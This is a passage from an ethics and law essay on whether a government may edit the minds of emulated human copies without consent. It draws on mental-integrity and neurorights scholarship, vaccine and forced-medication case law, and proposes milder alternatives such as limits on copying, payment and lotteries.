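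Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, think this conclusion is premature. Perhaps the only reason states shouldn't manipulate minds is that doing so usually causes more harm than good. If so, a government could answer the pilot by showing that its edits do more good than harm. If she has a right to mental integrity, she would still have a complaint, although a strong enough reason might outweigh it.

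Douglas and Forsberg offer two cases as better evidence for a right. A well-meaning barista notices that a customer looks a little down and secretly puts a mild antidepressant in his coffee, which lifts his mood for a few hours. Another customer looks wheezy, and she secretly gives him a mild asthma drug. The drugs interfere with the two men's bodies to about the same degree, but the antidepressant seems worse, or at least wrong in a different way. A separate duty not to interfere with people's minds would explain why. In 2021 Douglas and Forsberg weren't convinced that such arguments justify a legal right. In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas defends a right against mental interference, using cases like these and the idea that people own themselves, and therefore their minds.

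### The right to psychological continuity

Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, define mental integrity more narrowly. On their account, an action threatens someone's mental integrity only if it meets three conditions:

1. It involves direct access to her neural signalling and manipulates it.
2. She hasn't given informed consent.
3. It causes her physical or psychological harm.

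This right only covers changes that cause harm, so it doesn't protect a woman if someone secretly changes her preferences but leaves her no worse off. Ienca and Andorno therefore propose a separate right to psychological continuity, which protects a person's habitual thoughts, preferences and choices from changes others make without her consent, even if the changes are harmless and she can't perceive them. Their examples include advertising that uses stimuli people can't consciously register to make them prefer a product, and an experiment in which researchers used magnetic stimulation to make participants temporarily more positive about criticism of their country.

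The name is a little misleading, because psychological continuity in Parfit's sense survives almost any edit, and certainly the loss of a taste for coffee. Ienca and Andorno are concerned with whether someone experiences herself as the same person and behaves coherently. They cite a study of patients treated with deep brain stimulation, more than half of whom described feeling strange or unfamiliar to themselves, with remarks such as "I feel like a robot". A copy might feel like that after an edit that she survives on nearly every theory of identity. She could then rely on this right without arguing that she had become somebody else.

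### How far mental integrity reaches

Ligthart (2025), in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, compares three views of what the right to mental integrity covers.

On the control view, everyone has a right to control her own mental states. But nobody has much of this control. Thoughts arise without our choosing them, and we can't change a belief just by wanting to. Supporters of the view presumably mean that other people shouldn't interfere with our mental states, but that leaves open which kinds of interference violate the right.

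Ienca and Andorno's definition is the direct-harm view. Ligthart rejects its requirement that the interference be direct, which excludes anything that reaches the mind through the senses. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that threats of violence and the publication of sexual photographs can infringe mental integrity, so the requirement would take away protection that people now have. In our clan, it would also have the absurd result that a swindler who drives the pilot to despair with a lie he perfected on a stolen copy would not infringe her mental integrity, because he only talked to her, while an engineer who edited her to resist the lie might.

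Ligthart finds the harm requirement both too broad and too narrow. It is too broad because hearing someone you love sincerely call you a disappointment may be devastating, but you have no legal right not to hear it. It is too narrow because secretly running small electric currents through a man's brain to make him happier may not harm him at all, yet it seems a clear case of what the right should forbid. An edit that made copies more contented with their host would be very similar.

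Ligthart prefers the significance view, on which the right protects people from significant interference with their minds without consent. Douglas and Forsberg illustrate the threshold with an example about the body. If I wave my hand near your arm and the hairs quiver, the effect is too slight to infringe your bodily integrity. Bublitz similarly wants the right to cover substantial changes to mental functioning, abilities or important mental states, including unrequested "improvements".

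"Significant" is vague, but Ligthart replies that human rights law has many vague terms, which judges interpret case by case. He also thinks a fairly low threshold would cause little harm, because people implicitly consent to many everyday influences when they choose to read the news or listen to an argument, and because a government can sometimes justify infringing the right.

Ligthart is also wary of limiting the right to intended changes, because serious side effects would then fall outside it. This matters for random edits, where the regulator intends only to remove a weakness. If the pilot also loses her love of music, the regulator could call that an accident, but on his account the right still covers it.

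Douglas would add a condition about how the change is made. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'*, he thinks the right covers significant changes made through processes that are insensitive to the reasons for and against them. An edit is a very clear example, since it works whether or not the pilot has any reason to become warier. But a warning about a known swindle works by giving her a reason, which she can consider and reject.

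The table applies the three views to edits made without valid consent, and assumes for now that an emulated person's signals count as neural.

| View | Change nobody can notice | Shift in taste or mood | Change to values or memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Infringes, on a strict reading | Infringes | Infringes |
| Direct harm | Doesn't infringe | Infringes only if it harms her | Usually infringes, but not if it leaves her unharmed |
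| Significance | Probably doesn't infringe | Usually infringes | Infringes |

Shifts in taste or mood are the hardest to classify. Losing her taste for coffee does the pilot no harm, and by itself may not be significant either. Making her less cheerful probably counts as harm. Making her slower to trust strangers might not harm her in a desk job, but it could harm her as a pilot, because she has to rely on captains she has never met. On the significance view, the change in her trust infringes the right wherever she works.

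The direct-harm view is least convincing about large edits. If engineers deleted her memory of her brother's death, she might well feel better, and a regulator could then argue that such an intimate edit had infringed none of her rights. That seems a good reason to prefer the significance view.

On the significance view, an edit too slight to infringe the right probably won't stop a swindler, because engineers would have to change something she cares about to make her respond differently to a sick child's plea. A regulator that wants effective edits should expect to infringe the right and have to justify it.

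### A harmless change she never notices

Suppose engineers pause the pilot and make two small changes without asking her. They adjust some connection strengths without affecting what she thinks or feels, and they make her very slightly more patient. Neither change harms her, and she never finds out about either.

Douglas and Forsberg describe a similar case involving the body. An intruder enters your bedroom while you sleep and injects you with a tiny amount of sterile saline, which has no noticeable effect. He has clearly wronged you, and not only by entering the room. The obvious explanation is that he has infringed your right to bodily integrity. Courts apply this right to very small interferences; for example, taking a cheek swab without consent infringes it under the European Convention on Human Rights, though a swab is quick and usually painless.

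The adjusted connections are the closest equivalent to the saline, because they don't change the pilot's mind at all. But she may not have a body to interfere with. A biological woman can complain about the needle as well as anything the drug does to her mind, while an emulated woman may have only the second complaint unless the law treats her running file as her body. It probably should. Any unauthorised change to the file, however small, would then be a trespass, and a court could consider separately whether it had significantly altered her mind. Her host would still need to correct memory errors and move her between machines, but she could agree to routine maintenance in advance, as patients agree to be moved while under anaesthetic.

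The extra patience is a change to her mind, so the right to psychological continuity would cover it. On the significance view, it could be too slight to count. Ignoring one such change may be acceptable, but ignoring a hundred over a year, each just below the threshold, is not. A court would have to consider their combined effect.

A person can't complain about a change she doesn't know about, so someone else has to look for it. Bostrom and Shulman observe that digital minds could be mistreated invisibly inside a privately owned computer, and suggest something like the services that protect children from abuse. An inspector could be a digital mind that has full access to the machine, reports any crimes, and then discards its memories of the inspection. This would help, but checking whether anyone has altered the pilot might mean reading much of her mind, so she should have a say in that as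 well.

### What cognitive liberty adds

The right to refuse an edit is similar to mental integrity, but the two differ when a government puts pressure on people who refuse. Suppose the law fines every unaltered copy $10,000 a year, and the pilot pays. Nobody has altered her mind, so her mental integrity is intact, but the government has penalised her for a decision about her own mind. Cognitive liberty gives her grounds to object to the fine. It is less useful against secret edits because, as Ienca and Andorno point out, people can interfere with a mind without coercing anyone.

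Cognitive liberty also includes a right to change oneself. In Bublitz's version, people may choose whether and by what means to alter their minds, and others have a duty to promote this freedom. Dore-Horgan and Douglas, in *Thinking What We Want*, defend a moral right to acquire control over one's own thoughts. One of their examples is a man who has quit smoking but is distressed by unwanted thoughts about cigarettes. A copy who keeps giving her savings to anyone with a sad story might want an edit for similar reasons. If her clan forbade all edits to protect its reputation for uniform work, it would restrict her cognitive liberty.

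Letting people choose their own edits can undermine the defence it is supposed to help, because exact copies are likely to choose the same edit, such as becoming a little more confident, and could then share a new weakness. If too many chose the same edit, the regulator would have to restrict which edits people could choose, or offer volunteers a random choice from several. Either rule would limit their freedom, but much less than altering people who had refused would.

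A copy might also claim a right to stay like the rest of her clan. None of these writers proposes such a right, and it is hard to see how it could work. She can refuse to change, but whether she stays like the others also depends on them. If they all volunteered for edits, she would end up unlike them even though nobody had edited her. A right to prevent this would let her veto changes to other people's minds, which cognitive liberty forbids. At most, she can claim a right to stay as she is and to seek out others who have done the same.

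"As she is" means as she is now, even if an earlier edit made her that way. Zhao and Lin report Cassinadri and Ienca's argument that removing a brain implant against its user's wishes can violate her mental integrity and psychological continuity. A copy who has lived with an edit for years could rely on the same rights to stop engineers from reversing it.

If the attacker steals a copy at random, each refusal of an edit slightly increases the danger to copies with the same weakness, because the stolen copy is more likely to have it. Many of these copies will have refused too, and they have little basis for complaining about a risk they also impose on others who refuse. Volunteers whose edits failed have a better complaint. Suppose the limit is 20%, a tenth of edits fail, and 111,111 of a million copies refuse. The other 888,889 accept, but 88,889 of their edits fail, so 200,000 copies still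 have the weakness. Nearly half of those copies volunteered for the edit.

Still, the attacker would be the one interfering with the other copies' minds, not the copy who refuses. So her right to refuse conflicts with the government's duty to protect those copies, and with the needs of the patients and towns that depend on the clan, but not directly with the other copies' mental integrity. Whether those interests can justify overriding her refusal depends on when a government may limit these rights.

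### The law in late 2026

Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to "respect for his or her physical and mental integrity". Ligthart reports that a network of EU legal experts read this right fairly broadly and thought it applied to brainwashing and even to loud noise. In medicine and biology, the article also requires informed consent and prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings. A clan would therefore be relying on an article whose drafters wanted to prevent the copying of people, though they had biological cloning in mind.

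Article 17 of the UN's disability convention, adopted in 2006, gives disabled people the same right "on an equal basis with others". Article 15 forbids subjecting them to medical experiments without their consent, and trial copies would want the same protection. In *Mind, machine, and the law*, Bariffi (2026) explains that the convention conflicts with older treaties that permit involuntary psychiatric treatment under certain conditions. He also warns against using technology to "fix" people who differ from a supposed norm, a warning that applies well to a regulator that lists a woman's compassion as a security flaw.

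The European Convention on Human Rights doesn't mention mental integrity, but the European Court of Human Rights protects it as part of the right to respect for private life in Article 8. The effects on a person have to be "sufficiently adverse", and according to Ligthart the court hasn't developed this test much further. The court has applied the right to school bullying and damage to reputation, so a person doesn't need to show that they are mentally ill. It isn't clear whether making someone happier or more attentive would count as adverse.

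Chile was the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. Moreira and Vilaça (2026), in *Neurorights*, describe the 2021 amendment, which requires science and technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and the law to give special protection to brain activity and information derived from it. In 2023 the Chilean Supreme Court ruled in *Girardi v. Emotiv*, a case about a headset that records electrical activity in the brain. The court stressed that companies need specific, informed consent to process brain data. Because the ruling concerns companies' use of brain data, it doesn't settle what the amendment means for someone whose mind a government wants to change.

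In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which guides governments but doesn't bind them as a treaty would. Several Latin American legislatures have passed or are considering binding protections. Moreira and Vilaça report that the Argentine province of Misiones has passed a law protecting neural activity and mental autonomy, and that Mexico is debating a general law on neurorights. In April 2026, Brazil's Congress was still considering a constitutional amendment to protect mental integrity and a bill to prohibit forced brain modification.

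### Whether these laws could cover an emulated person

Legislators wrote all these laws for people with brains. The European texts protect "everyone", so a court would have to decide whether "everyone" includes an emulated woman. If the court included her, it could apply the words "mental integrity" to her in their ordinary sense.

Chile's wording is harder to apply to the pilot because it protects brain activity, and she has no brain. A sympathetic judge could extend the protection to her software because it does what a brain does. But the amendment also protects information derived from brain activity, and engineers make an emulation partly from recordings of a brain. A judge could therefore treat the pilot's file as protected information about the original woman. Engineers might then need the original woman's consent to edit the file, and the pilot's own refusal would have no legal effect.

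In their discussion of mental privacy, Ienca and Andorno observe that brain data are hard to separate from their source, a person's neural processing. With an emulated person, the data and the source are the same file, so a law that protects her only as data fails to protect her as a person. Their definition of mental integrity is similarly limited, because it covers only interference with neural signalling. We could read this to include simulated signals, but a government that wanted to alter copies would have an incentive to read it literally.

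*Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) shows how much such wording depends on a theory of the mind. Most proposals for the right seem to assume that the mind is inside the brain. Some philosophers disagree, and their best-known example is Otto, a man with dementia who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as another visitor would recall it. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, someone who tears out the page may have infringed his mental integrity.

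Tesink and colleagues' argument suggests a better way to write the law, although they don't argue that this theory is true, and Otto still has a brain as well as a notebook. The law could protect whatever physically produces a person's mental states, whether tissue, paper or a computer. An emulated woman would be a much clearer case than Otto, because we are assuming that she is conscious, and few people think a notebook is.

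Bostrom and Shulman propose that moral status doesn't depend on what a mind runs on, which leads to the same conclusion on moral grounds. If rewriting a biological woman's values without her consent would infringe her rights, it is hard to explain why an emulated woman with the same values should lack that protection.

The principle doesn't require identical treatment, though. Bostrom and Shulman accept that digital minds may need different rules on reproduction because they are so easy to copy, and that a society might have to restrict the principle to make it politically acceptable. A government could argue that exact copies also need different rules on alteration, because an attacker can practise on a stolen copy of an emulated woman but can't copy a biological one. That is a difference in the copies' circumstances. It might help to justify infringing their right to mental integrity, as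 an epidemic might help to justify a quarantine, but it doesn't show that they lack the right.

### Whether anyone needs new rights

Many legal scholars doubt that protecting the mind requires new rights. Bublitz, who did much to develop cognitive liberty, argues that existing human rights can address many of the concerns behind the recent proposals. Moreira and Vilaça report criticism that Chile's amendment may only repeat protections already implicit in privacy, mental integrity and freedom of thought, and that vague new provisions could restrict useful research. Critics also worry about rights inflation, in which so many desirable things are called human rights that the term loses its force. Proponents also disagree about which rights to add, which doesn't help their case. Ienca and Andorno propose four rights, while the NeuroRights Foundation promotes five, including free will and fair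 access to mental augmentation, according to *Neurorights vs. neuroprediction and lie detection*.

Ienca and Andorno reply that their proposals meet the usual tests for a new human right, such as protecting something fundamentally important and being precise enough to create identifiable duties. They compare the case to genetics, which led to international recognition of a right not to know one's own genetic information.

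The critics seem right about psychological continuity. Ienca and Andorno need a separate right for it mainly because they define mental integrity in terms of harm. If mental integrity covers every significant interference, as Ligthart proposes, it already covers most of the harmless changes that worry them. The rest are too slight to be significant, and it is doubtful that each of them should be a human rights case.

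The critics' position is even stronger for emulated people, because older rights protect persons in general terms, while many of the new ones refer to brains, neural data or neurotechnology. A country that replaced the general wording with specific wording could make its law clearer for people with brains but accidentally exclude emulated people.

Relying on general wording also has a drawback, because emulated people would have to wait for a court to decide that it applies to them. If the pilot ran a thousand times faster than a human, a three-year case would last 3,000 years for her, and the engineers might alter her many times before the judgment. A new list of neurorights would probably help her less than a short statute declaring that emulated people are persons and that nobody may alter them without their consent while a court considers their case.

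## When an alteration may be imposed on someone who refuses

Suppose the harbour pilot understands the edit, nobody has put pressure on her, and she refuses it. Her right to mental integrity may not protect her, because governments may infringe some rights if they have a good enough reason. Ligthart assumes that mental integrity, like bodily integrity, is usually one of these qualified rights. Police may take blood from a suspect for DNA analysis without his consent if they need the evidence, and doctors may treat some patients against their will if medically necessary. The legislature would have to show that its mandate belongs with these exceptions.

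### The steps for limiting a right

Human rights courts ask whether a limit on a right has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. The most useful case for comparison is the European Court of Human Rights' *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021). Czech law requires children to be vaccinated against nine diseases. Pavel Vavřička refused to have his two teenage children vaccinated against polio, hepatitis B and tetanus, and the authorities fined him, which cost him about €110 including costs. Nursery schools refused or withdrew places for five other children who lacked required vaccines. Vavřička and the five children complained that these measures violated their right to respect for private life, and the court ruled against them by 16 votes to one.

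A basis in law means a rule that people can look up and that is precise enough for them to foresee its effects on them reasonably well. The Czech parliament had created the duty in a statute and left the details to a ministry, and the court accepted this. A legislature could therefore leave the choice of edits to a regulator. But a Czech parent could read in the ministry's decree which vaccines his child would get. Our bill specifies only that a regulator will choose the size of the alteration, and if the edits are random, even the regulator can't predict their effects. To pass this step, the bill should at least set a maximum size and list the parts of a mind that engineers may not touch.

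The bill would easily pass the next step, because protecting health and protecting the rights of others are legitimate aims. If a government wanted edits that also made copies more productive, it might cite the country's economic well-being, which is another legitimate aim but much too weak to justify altering someone's mind.

To show that a limit on a right is necessary, a government must identify a pressing social need and give relevant and sufficient reasons for its policy. The Czech government could cite expert advice that vaccination rates might fall if vaccination were recommended rather than required, and a broad consensus that the vaccines were safe and effective. The court added that states have a duty to protect the lives of people in their territory. A government that ignored a known threat to a million copies might therefore violate their rights. But to justify compulsory edits,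 it would need evidence that the threat was real, that the edits worked, and that too few copies would volunteer. As the arithmetic for the clan showed, compulsion can be necessary only within a narrow range of failure rates and refusals, and nobody can yet measure the failure rate.

How closely judges examine such evidence depends on the margin of appreciation, the room they leave for a government's own judgement. In Vavřička's case the margin was wide, partly because the case concerned health policy and partly because Czech law didn't allow anyone to vaccinate a child by force. The margin is narrower when an important part of someone's identity is at stake, as it would be in an edit to her values. The one dissenting judge, Krzysztof Wojtyczek, thought it should have been narrow even for vaccines. According to Nugraha, Montero Regules and Vrancken's *Vavřička and Others v. The Czech Republic*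 (2022), he also wanted the court to assess each disease separately. A court that followed him would ask the regulator to justify each kind of edit instead of alteration in general.

Proportionality is the hardest step for the mandate. Ligthart points out that more severe infringements need stronger reasons. Putting a needle into someone without his consent takes less justification than operating on him. He thinks the severity of interfering with a mind plausibly depends on how much control the person keeps. We can question what we hear or read before it changes us, but we usually have little or no control over how a drug or an electric current affects the brain. The pilot would have no control over an edit, so even a harmless one would need strong reasons, and one that caused anxiety or memory loss would need stronger reasons still.

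Some philosophers would also consider intention. Ligthart discusses Birks and Buyx's argument that altering an offender's brain may be harder to justify than imprisoning him, even if prison does equal damage to his mind, because the damage from prison is a side effect. A regulator might likewise argue that all the effects of an edit are side effects, except the removal of the weakness. This defence fails if the weakness is the pilot's compassion, because the edit is intended to remove it. Ligthart doubts that intention matters so much in law, because a government can normally justify an infringement only by showing that it was deliberately pursuing a legitimate aim.

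The size of the risk matters too. The Czech government told the court that of about 100,000 children vaccinated each year, five or six suffer serious and possibly lifelong damage. The court thought a state could ask people to accept a "remote risk" of this kind for the sake of those who can't have vaccines. In our example of an agreement before the scan, an edit seriously harms 1% of copies, or 1,000 in every 100,000, which is more than 160 times the Czech rate.

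The court allowed the Czech government to make the tetanus vaccine compulsory, even though tetanus doesn't spread from person to person and the vaccine protects only the child who gets it. An alteration similarly protects mainly the copy who accepts it. But the court was relying on the state's obligation to put the interests of children first. That reasoning doesn't clearly support the mandate, because the pilot is an adult, and adults may normally take risks with their own lives that they couldn't take with a child's.

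### Rights that no aim can outweigh

Some rights don't allow this kind of balancing. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone freedom of thought, conscience and religion, but it permits limits only on the freedom to "manifest one's religion or beliefs". A government with good reasons may therefore stop people from acting on a belief, but it may not interfere with the belief itself. One reason for the difference is that a thought harms nobody until someone acts on it. Another is that a government that could change people's thoughts could also remove their objections to being governed this way.

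Ligthart describes indoctrination, brainwashing and re-education camps as typical violations of freedom of thought. An edit that made the pilot stop believing in a cause would achieve the same result more efficiently, so it should be banned too. The ban can't cover every edit, though, because courts allow some compulsory psychiatric treatment, which changes how patients think. It seems reasonable for the ban to protect her beliefs, values and opinions, but not her taste for coffee. Making her slower to trust strangers is a borderline case, since we could describe it as a change of temperament or as a change in her belief that most strangers are honest.

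The prohibition of inhuman treatment is also absolute, but it applies to the mind only when the suffering is severe. An edit that left a copy in constant terror would violate it. It is less clear whether an edit that left 99 copies well and one terrified would do so, but a regulator who discovered this and continued would have difficulty claiming that the terror was an accident.

Article 7 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty adopted in 1966, also forbids medical or scientific experiments on people without their free consent. After the Second World War, doctors who had experimented on prisoners in Nazi camps argued at their trial that the results could save many lives. If courts weighed such benefits, they would often have to approve the experiment, because it harms a few people and its results can help everyone who comes later. Emulation widens the gap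 between the number harmed and the number helped, since what engineers learn from ten copies could protect a million.

Nobody has ever altered an emulated person, so the first alterations would be experiments, whatever the government called them. The mandate could start only after enough volunteers had tried an edit, and without volunteers it couldn't start. If engineers gave each of 800,000 copies a different, untested random edit, a court might reasonably decide that the government was conducting 800,000 experiments. Testing the method on volunteers would answer this objection only if the results of one random edit were a good guide to the results of others.

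### What earlier courts allowed

More than a century before the Czech case, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a compulsory vaccination law in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). In February 1902, smallpox was spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the city's board of health ordered residents to get vaccinated. Ballotpedia's *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* recounts that a pastor, Henning Jacobson, refused because he and his son had reacted badly to earlier vaccinations. He challenged the law's five-dollar penalty as an invasion of his liberty.

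The judges also set a limit on this power. In a passage reproduced in the Curry International Tuberculosis Center's *Jacobson vs Massachusetts* (2023), they warned that a state might use it in ways "so arbitrary and oppressive" that courts would have to intervene. They presumed that legislatures intend exceptions for such cases, even if the law doesn't state them. Since Jacobson faced only a fine, the court didn't have to decide whether the city could have vaccinated him by force.

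The Czech case also left that question open. In *Anti-vaxxers before the Strasbourg Court*, Ważyńska-Finck (2021) notes that the case concerned the routine vaccination of children against well-known diseases, and that the judges didn't decide whether a sincere and serious objection of conscience could exempt someone. They found only that Vavřička hadn't explained his beliefs well enough. They also said that their conclusion stood even though milder measures might exist, which Nugraha and colleagues find striking because the court would normally examine such alternatives itself. If a government wanted to alter the pilot by force, judges would have much more reason to ask what else it had tried.

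American courts have allowed the government to alter people's minds by force, but only in narrow circumstances. Walter Harper, imprisoned for robbery in Washington state, had a serious mental illness and a long record of assaults. He took antipsychotic drugs voluntarily for years, then refused them in 1982, and prison doctors medicated him against his will for about a year. In *Washington et al. v. Harper* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may forcibly medicate a prisoner who has a serious mental illness and is a danger to himself or others, as long as the treatment serves his medical interest.

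The judges accepted that the drugs interfered substantially with Harper's liberty, but they applied a lenient test because he was in prison. They limited their decision to antipsychotic drugs and didn't consider his claim that the treatment violated his freedom of speech. The pilot meets none of their conditions, since she is healthy, free and not violent. She is dangerous only in that somebody else might manipulate her, which is true to some extent of everyone.

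The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sell v. United States* (2003) concerned a defendant who wasn't mentally fit to stand trial. According to the Global Health and Human Rights Database, he was facing charges of fraud and attempted murder and refused the antipsychotic drugs that staff at a prison medical centre recommended. The judges asked whether the government could medicate a defendant solely to put him on trial for serious but nonviolent crimes. They allowed it under conditions that a guide from Cuyahoga County, Ohio, summarises:

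1. The treatment is medically appropriate.
2. It is substantially unlikely to have side effects that make the trial unfair.
3. No less intrusive alternative would work.
4. It is necessary to further important government interests in the trial.

The Christian Science Monitor's *To stand trial, defendants can be medicated by force* reports that Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that such cases "may be rare". Critics say they later became routine. The judges didn't recognise a fundamental right to refuse medication. They also didn't end Sell's own dispute, and The New York Times reported that the government could try again under the new test.

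These courts let governments penalise healthy people who refused a vaccine, and let them forcibly medicate mentally ill people when the treatment was medically appropriate. None of the four cases allowed a government to alter a healthy adult's mind for anyone's protection. A court that upheld the mandate would have to combine the vaccine cases, where nobody used force, with the drug cases, where the patient was ill.

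### Endangering others and easy rescue

Philosophers who defend compulsory vaccination often begin with the duty not to endanger others. Jessica Flanigan compares refusing a vaccine to firing a gun into the air in celebration. The shooter doesn't mean to hurt anybody, but we may still stop her, because she has no right to impose a deadly risk on the people around her.

An unaltered copy imposes much less risk on the rest of her clan, at most one in a million for each vulnerable copy. But she may be a real danger to outsiders. If she works as a ship's pilot, an attacker who took her over could run a tanker into a harbour wall. The port may therefore insist that she change her job, just as it may refuse to employ a human pilot with poor eyesight. But it may not force the alteration on her, or eye surgery on him, because taking them off the ships is enough to protect other people.

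Other defenders of vaccine mandates, including Alberto Giubilini, appeal to a duty of easy rescue. If you can save a child from drowning in a shallow pond and would only get your clothes wet, you ought to do it. Vaccination is similar, because each person accepts a small burden and together they prevent serious harm. Some countries also punish by law people who fail to help in an emergency when they could have done so safely.

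For the clan, it is hard to find an edit that counts as an easy rescue, meaning one that protects others without much burden to the copy. A change that nobody can notice would hardly burden her, but it would probably protect nobody. Removing her inability to turn away a sick child might protect a town, but she may value that trait more than anything else about herself. An edit to her general wariness might fall in between. If it burdened her little and protected many people, she would have a good moral reason to accept it. Engineers still wouldn't be entitled to impose it, since even countries that punish a failure to rescue don't operate on people to make them more willing to rescue others.

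A vaccine also leaves its recipient's mind as it was. Someone vaccinated against his will can still complain, vote against the government and refuse the next dose. An altered copy may have lost some of the values that led her to object. The law would then have weakened opposition to itself, even if nobody intended this, and later legislatures would hear fewer complaints than the policy deserved.

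### Compulsory moral enhancement

The closest philosophical debate about changing minds to prevent disasters concerns moral enhancement, the use of drugs or other biological methods to make people behave better. In 2008, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that scientific progress was making it easier for a few malicious people to kill enormous numbers of others. They thought that if researchers found safe ways to make people more moral, there would be strong reasons to make these methods compulsory, as education is, because the people who most needed them would be the least likely to volunteer.

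John Harris objected that people need the freedom to do wrong, because there is little virtue in doing what one couldn't help doing. Vojin Rakić agreed with Persson and Savulescu that people often fail to do what they believe is right, and that enhancement might help, but he argued that it should be voluntary because compulsion gives up too much freedom for the sake of survival. Parker Crutchfield argued in 2019 that if moral enhancement should be compulsory, governments should administer it secretly, because a secret programme would better meet the standards of public health ethics, including liberty and autonomy.

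Persson and Savulescu's argument gives the mandate less support than it may seem to. They wanted to improve the motives of people who might cause a disaster, but the mandate would alter the victims and leave the attacker unchanged. It might even make some victims worse people. A copy who could turn away a sick child would be safer from swindlers but, by most people's standards, less good. Persson and Savulescu's point about volunteers doesn't apply, because a copy who is easy to manipulate may well want protection.

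Crutchfield's proposal for secret alterations would be easy to carry out on emulated people, since engineers could edit a copy while she was paused. It would also improve security, because she couldn't tell an attacker what had changed. But a copy who doesn't know about an edit can't appeal against it, claim an exemption or ask for compensation if it harms her. A secret mandate would also violate the requirement that people be able to look up the law. If people knew that the programme existed but not whom it had altered, every copy would have reason to wonder whether her opinions were her own.

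### Self-defence and the greater evil

A government might say it is defending people from a catastrophe. Bradley and Saad imagine an emulation, Emma, whose makers destroy many versions of her because she might become dangerous. They consider the same defence for the makers, and compare the destruction to assassinating innocent scientists because somebody could misuse their abilities and cause a catastrophe. The pilot is in a better position than the scientists because she has no special ability to cause harm, only an ordinary weakness that a million other people share.

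So many people share it because someone decided to make identical copies. Bradley and Saad argue that whoever knowingly creates a danger can hardly plead self-defence when dealing with it, and this seems right about a company that copied one woman a million times because it was cheaper than training different workers. The company can't demand that the copies give up part of their minds to make its business safe. The copies didn't choose to be numerous. Their original may have agreed to it before the scan, but it is harsh to hold each copy fully responsible for a decision that mainly benefited her employer.

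The argument doesn't settle what a government may do to protect other people. Patients in a hospital run by copies had no part in creating the danger, and they don't lose their claim to protection because a company behaved badly. But the argument does show that the company should pay for better security, replacement workers and compensation before anyone asks a copy to change. A government that licensed the copying, or taxed its profits while ignoring the risk, shares some of the responsibility.

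Defenders of the mandate could instead argue that altering copies by force is wrong but that leaving them vulnerable would be a greater evil. Bradley and Saad reply that many atrocities began with people harming outsiders to benefit their own group, so we should start out sceptical of such claims. For the same reason, we should worry if a human majority votes to edit the minds of a digital minority. Bradley and Saad leave open whether preventing a greater evil could ever justify harming someone, but they think the standard of proof should be extremely high.

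Emma's makers could claim that if they treated her well, a less ethical competitor would overtake them. Bradley and Saad answer that every company can reason this way, and that doing so creates the race they fear. The same reply applies to employers, who might say that they must keep running identical copies because their rivals do, and that alteration is therefore the only way to reduce the risk. A law that limited copying for all employers would remove this excuse.

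### Milder means

Limits on copying reduce the danger by keeping clans smaller. Suppose 600,000 members of our clan are running and 400,000 are unstarted files. If the law barred operators from starting the files, one attack could destroy at most 600,000 people instead of 1,000,000, and nobody would have to be altered. Employers would lose labour, and the limit would restrict copies who wanted to copy themselves. It would also come too late for those already running, who would all remain vulnerable to the same attack. But as a rule for future clans, it is much easier to justify than mandatory alteration.

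Payment could attract volunteers, but exact copies that had just been loaded would all accept the same minimum amount. If that amount were $50,000, an offer of $49,000 would persuade none of them, and an offer of $51,000 would persuade them all. Paying 800,000 people $50,000 each would cost $40 billion. A mandate would shift that cost to the copies, because each would lose something she wouldn't have sold for less. Payment is acceptable only if a copy can safely refuse it. An operator who offered her another year of computing time would be threatening to stop running her if she said no.

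If volunteers still fell short, a lottery could limit how many refusals the law overrode. Suppose 300,000 copies refuse when the clan can bear only 200,000 refusals. The government needs to alter 100,000 of them, so a fair draw would give each a one-in-three chance of being altered. Altering all 300,000 would be disproportionate, because two-thirds of the alterations would be unnecessary. The lottery doesn't make it right to alter the 100,000, but it keeps the government from choosing whose objections to ignore.

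Exemptions are harder to design for a clan than for an ordinary population. The medical exemption in Czech law has a fairly simple equivalent, covering copies for whom tests predict serious harm or whose work depends on the trait. An exemption for conscience is more difficult. The Czech Constitutional Court told officials to consider how serious, consistent and credible a person's reasons are, along with the risk to society. In an ordinary population few people may pass such a test, but if one freshly loaded copy passes it, her exact copies should too. A single successful appeal could therefore exempt hundreds of thousands of people and end the mandate. It would be odd to call an objection sincere and then reject it because too many people sincerely share it. If the risk to others made it impossible to exempt them all, a lottery would be fairer than pretending that some were less sincere.

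Another possibility is to keep refusers away from work where an attacker could use them to hurt others. The European Court of Human Rights regarded excluding unvaccinated children from nursery school as protective rather than punitive, and stressed that the exclusion was temporary and that the children could still go to primary school. Moving the pilot to a desk job might pass a similar test, but cutting off her contact with other people or the computing time she needs to stay awake would not. Keeping her away from risky work leaves her as vulnerable to attack as before, but she has chosen to take that risk.

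A government might reply that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected seclusion and physical restraints as alternatives to medicating Harper, partly because they were costly and because restraints work only briefly and can injure prisoners and staff. These objections have little force for the pilot, who would be perfectly safe in another job. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum raised another objection in response to Sell's case, telling Psychiatric News that confining a defendant without treatment neglects how severely people with psychosis suffer. The pilot isn't suffering from anything that an edit would cure, so she loses nothing medically if the government doesn't edit her.

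A mandate to edit people would be unfair without compensation for those it injures, though compensation wouldn't make the edit voluntary. The European Court said that compensation for injuries was relevant to judging a system of compulsory vaccination, but not decisive in that case because none of the children had been vaccinated against their parents' wishes. Czech law had a gap from January 2014 to April 2020, when people injured by a properly administered compulsory vaccine lost their automatic claim to compensation. A legislature should close any such gap before anyone is altered. Bradley and Saad expect markets will often fail to provide promised benefits to digital minds, just as most shoppers prefer cheap meat to meat from animals that had good lives. It would therefore be safer to collect the compensation money from employers in advance.

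### Who should decide

Even a good rule can do harm if one authority applies it to everybody. Chomanski distrusts officials who protect emulated people, and his reasons apply equally to a regulator who alters them. He considers three ways to restrain whoever has power over emulations and finds problems with each.

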